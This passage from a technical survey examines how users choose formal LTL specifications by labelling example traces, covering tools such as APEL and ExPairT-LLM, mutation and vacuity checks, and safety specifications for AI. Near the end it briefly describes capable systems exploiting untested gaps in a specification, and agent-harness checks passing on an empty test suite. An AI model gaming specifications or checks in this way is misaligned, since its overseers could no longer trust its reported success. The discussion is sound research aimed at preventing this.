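| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |

The students' answers helped most on hard requests, where they raised accuracy by 30 percentage points. Codex was often wrong on these requests, but its candidates nearly always included a correct query. For 31% of extra hard requests, none of the candidates was correct, so the students' answers could not have led to a correct query.

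The examples also exposed mistakes in the experts' queries. For "Who is the youngest person?", an expert's query returned a single name even when several people shared the lowest age. Another query listed singers with their number of concerts, but left out singers who had given none. Both queries look right, but a small database containing such a case makes the mistake obvious.

The standard behind the 75% may slightly favour APEL, because two of the researchers set it by answering the same kind of APEL questions as the students. They settled their disagreements by discussion and corrected 61 of the 240 expert queries as a result. To limit any bias, they kept the experts' version wherever a request was ambiguous, and the dataset's corresponding author endorsed their corrections.

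TiCoder applies a similar idea to ordinary programs by having users check tests written by a language model. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues studied this with 15 programmers, who judged generated code correctly more often when they used the tests. The sample is small and the participants could read code, so the study provides little evidence about people who can't read the language of the specification.

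As with both tools, people choosing between specifications can judge a concrete result without understanding the formal text that produced it. But the tools' accuracy figures don't apply to specifications, because the tasks differ. APEL's students chose among up to six query results or "none of the above", instead of accepting or rejecting a single example. A test in TiCoder specifies the output for one input, whereas a label on a trace records only whether the behaviour is acceptable.

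### Language models as judges

A language model could answer the questions at little cost in place of a person, who may get tired. *ExPairT-LLM* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) tests this for choosing between programs. It groups the candidate programs by their outputs and has a model compare the outputs two at a time.

In their example, the task is to compute the length of a string. For the input "Banana", the candidates return 6, 5 or 4, and the model chooses 6 over each of the others. Two programs return 6, one because it computes the length and the other because it always returns 6. The model must then determine whether these two are equivalent and, if not, give an input on which they differ. It gives "Apple", and the tool runs both programs to confirm that they differ on this input. The model chooses 5 over 6, which leaves the program that computes the length.

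Every output is compared with every other, and the one with the most wins is selected. This gives some protection against wrong answers. With five different outputs, the right one can lose one comparison and still win three, which is enough if no other output wins more than two. The protection is weaker with only two or three outputs, and it fails if the model's answers are consistently based on a wrong interpretation of the task.

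On four standard sets of programming problems, the method's success rate was on average 13.0% higher than the best earlier selection method's. It also improved on single answers from models that reason at length before replying, by 18.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.8% for o1-mini. Those models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes in both programming and judging.

The experiment assumes that at least one candidate is correct and that the task description determines what "correct" means. Programming benchmarks are built to satisfy both assumptions, but requests for specifications often don't satisfy them. Prasad and colleagues object more generally to using one model to check another, because both may be wrong in the same way and neither can detect an error in the request itself.

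Their objection is strongest where the requirement is ambiguous or the user hasn't decided what they want. Where the wording determines the label, as it does for `_` in VarNames, a model might well be more reliable than a hurried participant. A tool could have a model label each example several times and show the user the ones it labels inconsistently. It should also show the user some of the consistently labeled ones, since a model that misreads the requirement may do so every time. ExPairT-LLM doesn't test this combination, and it compares programs rather than specifications, so it's still unknown how well a model would do on PICK's problems.

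### What simulated users can measure

In experiments with simulated users, such as the ARTEMIS trials, a program designed to give the right answers takes the user's place. These experiments can measure how many questions a method needs, but not whether people answer them correctly.

APEL is one of the few tools tested with both simulated and human users. Zhong and colleagues report that it reached 91% accuracy with a simulated user on 517 requests, after an average of 1.8 questions. The candidates included a correct query for 94% of the requests, so the simulated user missed an available correct query in about 3% of cases, compared with 13% for students. The comparison is rough, because the students worked on a smaller set of requests and the researchers scored their choices against the corrected queries. But Socrates, a multiple-choice tool, also did better with a simulated user than with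 students.

A simulated user can also choose the wrong result if the specification it follows is wrong. APEL's simulated user followed the experts' original queries, and the researchers later found that about a quarter of those they checked needed correction. Where the expert's query was wrong, the experiment would count the tool as successful for returning that wrong query.

Adding random mistakes makes a simulation more realistic, but people's mistakes are concentrated on particular examples, such as a name made of underscores. People also lose interest. Some students in the APEL study found the work so boring that they wouldn't want to do it again.

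Questions that no person could answer can score better in simulations. Zhong and colleagues compared APEL's small databases with the full sample databases that came with the requests. When the simulated user answered one question per request, the full databases gave 86% accuracy and the small ones 81%. But the full databases averaged 33,295 records, while the small ones contained about 10 records in total across all the questions for a request.

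## What the chosen specification has not been tested on

A session ends with the candidate that best fits the labels among those the tool compared. Any finite set of labels is also consistent with many other formulas, and the user may have wanted one of those.

### Other formulas that fit the same labels

A short session on the light panel shows the problem. The tool starts with the three candidates from the first section, `G(r → F b)`, `r → F b` and `G(X r → (X b ∨ F b))`, and the user labels three traces:

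1. All dark, then red, then dark for ever: reject. This eliminates `r → F b`.
2. Red, then dark for ever: reject. This eliminates `G(X r → (X b ∨ F b))`.
3. Red, then blue, then dark for ever: accept.

The survivor, `G(r → F b)`, agrees with all three labels. So does this formula:

`G(r → (b ∨ X b))`

Suppose the user had wanted a deadline all along, with blue coming on no later than the state after red. The tool would then have returned the wrong formula even though every label was correct. The returned formula accepts the trace "red, dark, blue, then dark for ever", but the intended formula rejects it. No candidate had a deadline, so the tool did not need this trace to choose between them.

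However many repeating traces the user labels correctly for `G(r → F b)`, some formula with a deadline also fits all the labels. Each trace the user accepts has a beginning and a repeating part, so there is a longest wait between a red light and the next blue one. A formula whose deadline exceeds the longest wait in every accepted trace accepts them all. It also rejects every trace that `G(r → F b)` rejects, because a panel that turns blue on by a deadline also does so eventually.

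### How far finite examples determine a formula

Ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026) treat this problem more generally in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, asking when a finite set of labelled examples determines an LTL formula. They say a set uniquely characterises a formula relative to a class of formulas if the formula fits every label and any other formula in the class that does so is equivalent to it.

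Whether a set of labels singles out one specification depends on the class of formulas being considered. For example, `r ∧ X r` means that red is on in the first two states. On traces with only two states, three labels are enough to single it out if the class contains only formulas built from red and green with X and "and": accept "red, red", reject "dark, red" and reject "red, dark". These labels are no longer enough if the class also allows "or", because `(r ∧ X r) ∨ g` fits them too.

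For finite traces, ten Cate and colleagues work out exactly which sets of operators guarantee that every formula has a finite characterising set. There are six largest such operator sets, all of them weak. None contains U, and none contains both "and" and "or". Formulas such as `G(r → F b)` fall outside all six.

Repeating traces help with some formulas. For example, `F(r ∧ g)` requires red and green to be on together at some point, while its rivals require only that they take turns some number of times, as in `F(r ∧ F(g ∧ F r))`. A finite trace in which red and green take turns can rule out only the rivals that require no more turns than it contains. A repeating trace in which they alternate forever rules out every rival, because it satisfies all of them but never has red and green on together.

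No single repeating trace can distinguish `F b` from all of its versions with deadlines. If blue comes on in the hundredth state, a deadline of a hundred states accepts the trace as well. Ten Cate and colleagues solve this with a "transfinite" trace, in which infinitely many dark states come before a blue one. With such traces, every formula built from F, "and" and "or" has a finite characterising set, but this guarantee fails if the class also allows "not" or X. Transfinite traces are useful in proofs, but no real panel could produce one.

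A proof in the full version of the paper shows how to build a rival when the class has X, "and" and "not". Take the formula `r` (red is on in the first state), and suppose the user has rejected two traces: "dark for ever" and "dark, then red for ever". The rival adds an alternative that differs from one rejected trace in the third state and from the other in the fourth:

`r ∨ (X X r ∧ X X X ¬r)`

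This formula rejects both traces and accepts every trace that starts with red, so it fits all the labels. But it also accepts "dark, dark, red, then dark for ever", which `r` rejects. If the user rejects more traces, the same method adds a condition for each.

A tool therefore can't identify a formula among all of LTL just by asking enough questions. It has to limit the formulas it considers, for example to a list of candidates or to a maximum length. Its result then means that no other formula within that limit fits the labels.

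A tool can also limit its search by trying formulas in a fixed order and returning the first that fits the examples. Ten Cate and colleagues show that, for such a learner, every LTL formula on finite traces has a "characteristic sample", a finite set of examples after which further correct labels never change the answer. The sample only has to rule out formulas earlier in the order. But the result then depends on the order as well as on the user's labels. If shorter formulas come first, the learner returns `G(r → F b)` before it considers any deadline, and keeps returning it until the user rejects a trace with a long wait.

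The most practical idea in the paper is the schematic example, a pattern that stands for many traces, such as "any number of dark states, then blue". Accepting the pattern means accepting every trace that fits it, which rules out every deadline for `F b` at once. On finite traces, such patterns can characterise every formula built from "and", "or" and a strict version of F (at some *later* point). Ten Cate and colleagues believe that patterns can't do this for all of LTL, but have not proved it. They also don't test whether people can judge a pattern as reliably as a single trace. A user might accept a pattern after imagining only short waits, so a tool should show a very long instance next to it.

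### Examples the survivor accepts and rejects

After choosing a candidate, the user should first look at more examples of what it accepts and rejects. Prasad and colleagues suggest this for critical systems, where a user may care more about understanding the specification than about saving work. PICK can keep generating pairs of examples, one that the chosen candidate accepts and one that it rejects. These can include cases on which all the original candidates agreed, where a mistake they shared would show up.

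Variety matters more than number here. For `G(r → F b)`, a solver could look for accepted traces of several kinds:

- Red never comes on.
- Blue comes on without any red light.
- Red comes on twice before a single blue light.
- Red and blue come on together.

The user may not have thought about some of these. For instance, if the blue light confirms that an operator has dealt with an alarm, one confirmation for two alarms may not be acceptable.

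### A second round against mutations

The next check makes small changes to the survivor and treats the results as new candidates. The tool first discards any mutation that contradicts an existing label. In the session above, removing the G gives `r → F b`, which the user's first label has already ruled out. Requiring blue to stay on for ever, `G(r → F G b)`, conflicts with the third label. Four other mutations fit all three labels:

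| Mutation | Meaning | Separating trace | `G(r → F b)` | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `G(r → (b ∨ X b))` | blue by the next state at the latest | red, dark, blue, then dark for ever | accept | reject |
| `G(r → X F b)` | blue in a later state than red | red and blue together, then dark for ever | accept | reject |
| `G(r → (b ∨ X(¬r U b)))` | no second red before blue | red, red, blue, then dark for ever | accept | reject |
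| `F r → F b` | if red ever comes on, blue comes on at some time, even earlier | blue, red, then dark for ever | reject | accept |

Four questions test all four mutations, but three may be enough. The trace with two red lights also breaks the deadline, because blue comes on two states after the first red. If the user accepts this trace, that rules out both mutations. If the user rejects it, the tool still has to ask about "red, dark, blue" to find out whether the delay or the second red light was the problem.

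If the user rejects "red, dark, blue", then `G(r → F b)` is wrong and `G(r → (b ∨ X b))` replaces it. No other deadline of this form fits, because the user has accepted a wait of one state and rejected a wait of two. The tool should check the new formula against all the earlier labels and then mutate it too.

If the user accepts the trace, they rule out a deadline of one state but not of two. The tool could double the wait in each new trace, and it would soon reach a wait that the user would reject if there were any deadline. Asking the user "Is there a longest acceptable wait?" is quicker and covers every length. The mutations should therefore suggest questions about the requirement as well as traces to label.

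A mutation round can find only the kinds of mistake that its mutations represent. For a requirement about behaviour over time, it makes sense to vary deadlines, the order of events, how often something must happen and when the rule applies.

If a program already exists, a tool can mutate the program instead. *MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) does this for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It introduces faults into a program and checks whether the faulty version still satisfies its specification. If so, the specification may be too weak. Amaral and Mendes ran the tool on 794 real programs, examined some of the undetected faults by hand, and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

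*SpecRL* (2026) uses a similar test without changing the program. A language model proposes wrong outputs for given inputs, such as results that are off by one, and the specification's score is the share it rejects. Neither method needs a person to label examples. But *SpecRL* counts an output as wrong if the program would not produce it, so if the program is faulty, a correct specification can lose points for accepting the right output.

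### Consequences it should and should not have

Labels test single cases, whereas a solver can check a consequence for every trace at once. The user names something that must follow from the requirement, and the solver looks for a trace that satisfies the specification but breaks the consequence. If red comes on infinitely often, for instance, blue should too:

`G F r → G F b`

This follows from `G(r → F b)` but not from `r → F b`.

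Listing what should *not* follow is just as important. The panel's specification should not imply `F b`, because blue has no reason to come on if red never does. The solver confirms this with an example in which the panel stays dark. In the building with the secure lab, all four repairs pass the security check, but the one that takes away every employee's keys also implies that no employee can own a key to an office. A manager who lists this as an unwanted consequence would notice the problem immediately.

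The manager can state such consequences in ordinary language, but someone still has to formalise them. They are often simpler than the specification, so mistakes are less likely. If a check fails, the mistake may be in the consequence, so the user should look at the solver's example before changing the specification.

### Trivial satisfaction

The last check is for what engineers call vacuous satisfaction, which depends on both the specification and the system it describes. A controller that never turns red on satisfies `G(r → F b)` without ever having to turn blue on. *LASA* (2025), which has language models write security properties for chips, uses a formula of the same form to explain the problem.

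A vacuous pass is easy to miss because most model checkers give a counterexample when a check fails but no example when it succeeds, as *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* points out. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes a finding by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always indicated a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the environment.

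A common test is to replace part of the formula and run the model checker again. Replacing `F b` in `G(r → F b)` with "false" gives a formula equivalent to `G ¬r` (red is never on). If the controller also passes this stricter check, red never comes on and the part about blue is never tested. The engineer can then ask for a trace in which red comes on and blue follows. If the controller can't produce one, either its design is faulty or the requirement doesn't apply to it.

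A version of the test can be run before a system exists. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) replaces one part of a specification with "false" and checks whether the original implies the changed version. If it does, that part has no effect. In `G(r → F(b ∨ X b))`, for example, `X b` adds nothing because `F` already covers every later state. The writer may have meant to express a deadline. `G(r → F b)` passes the test because it does not imply `G ¬r`, which is the result of replacing `b` with "false".

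Tools can largely automate these tests for temporal formulas. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks in AI agent harnesses, the software that runs an AI model's actions and decides whether its work is finished. Such a check might report success only because the test suite it runs contains no tests.

### Safety specifications for AI systems

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system's behaviour is safe, and a proof needs a formal statement of what "safe" means. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system satisfies the specification in that world model. They raise the possibility that AI could help with the specification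 by generating cases on which two candidates differ. No one has reported using PICK, ARTEMIS or the other tools from 2025 and 2026 to choose a safety specification of this kind.

The technique requires a way to compare the candidates, examples small enough to judge, and a judge who knows the right verdict. Applications that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss meet these requirements to very different degrees.

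| Specification | Can a tool compare candidates? | Are examples small? | Does a judge know the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI chip runs only in permitted places | yes | yes | yes, whoever sets the limits |
| A DNA synthesiser never makes certain pathogens | yes, for patterns of forbidden sequences | often not | only specialists, and not for every new sequence |
| A self-driving car follows a ranked set of rules | partly | often | usually, but people may disagree when rules conflict |
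| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | not exactly | no | often not |

The chip is the best fit. One candidate specification might require it to stop when it leaves the permitted area, and another might require it to stop whenever it cannot confirm that it is inside. A chip that loses its positioning signal inside the area and keeps running satisfies the first specification but violates the second. An official can judge whether the chip should be allowed to keep running without reading a formula.

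For the car, an example could show it crossing a solid line to avoid a cyclist. This may be acceptable under one ranking of the rules and unacceptable under another, and the picture makes the conflict clear. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that safety can be easier to formalise for a whole vehicle than for one component, such as the part that recognises objects. Working with the whole vehicle also makes examples easier to assess, since people can judge whether a car drove safely more easily than whether a neural network classified every image acceptably.

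The chatbot meets none of the three requirements. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what happens afterwards, so an example would have to include much more than the conversation. If the specification relies on neural networks to recognise harm, a solver may be unable to compare two versions exactly. Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, with borderline cases on which people disagree. One person's labels can't settle those cases, because the disagreement is about values. The examples could still help in the collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues favour for setting acceptable risks, by showing people exactly what they disagree about.

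People can't choose between two limits on the probability of harm by labelling traces. A rule such as "the chance of serious harm is below one in a million" applies to a whole system, and a single harmful trace does not show that the system breaks it. Distinguishing examples may still help people choose between two definitions of harm, while a public body could set the limit. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) similarly leaves the definition of harm open. It treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and works out cautious bounds on its probability.

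Gaps in a specification are more dangerous when a capable system optimises against it, because the system may exploit an untested difference between the specification and the intended property. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, a controller that has to satisfy `G(r → F b)` while using as little power as possible over the next year could postpone every blue light until the year is over, because the formula sets no deadline. An ordinary controller might never wait that long, in which case the missing deadline would do no harm.

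One precaution is to keep several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for cases where no single one is adequate. A verifier could then require the system to satisfy every candidate that still fits the labels. On the panel, a controller that turns blue on in the state after red satisfies both the surviving specification and all its deadline versions. But the combined requirements may forbid useful behaviour or be impossible to satisfy, in which case people still have to choose between them.
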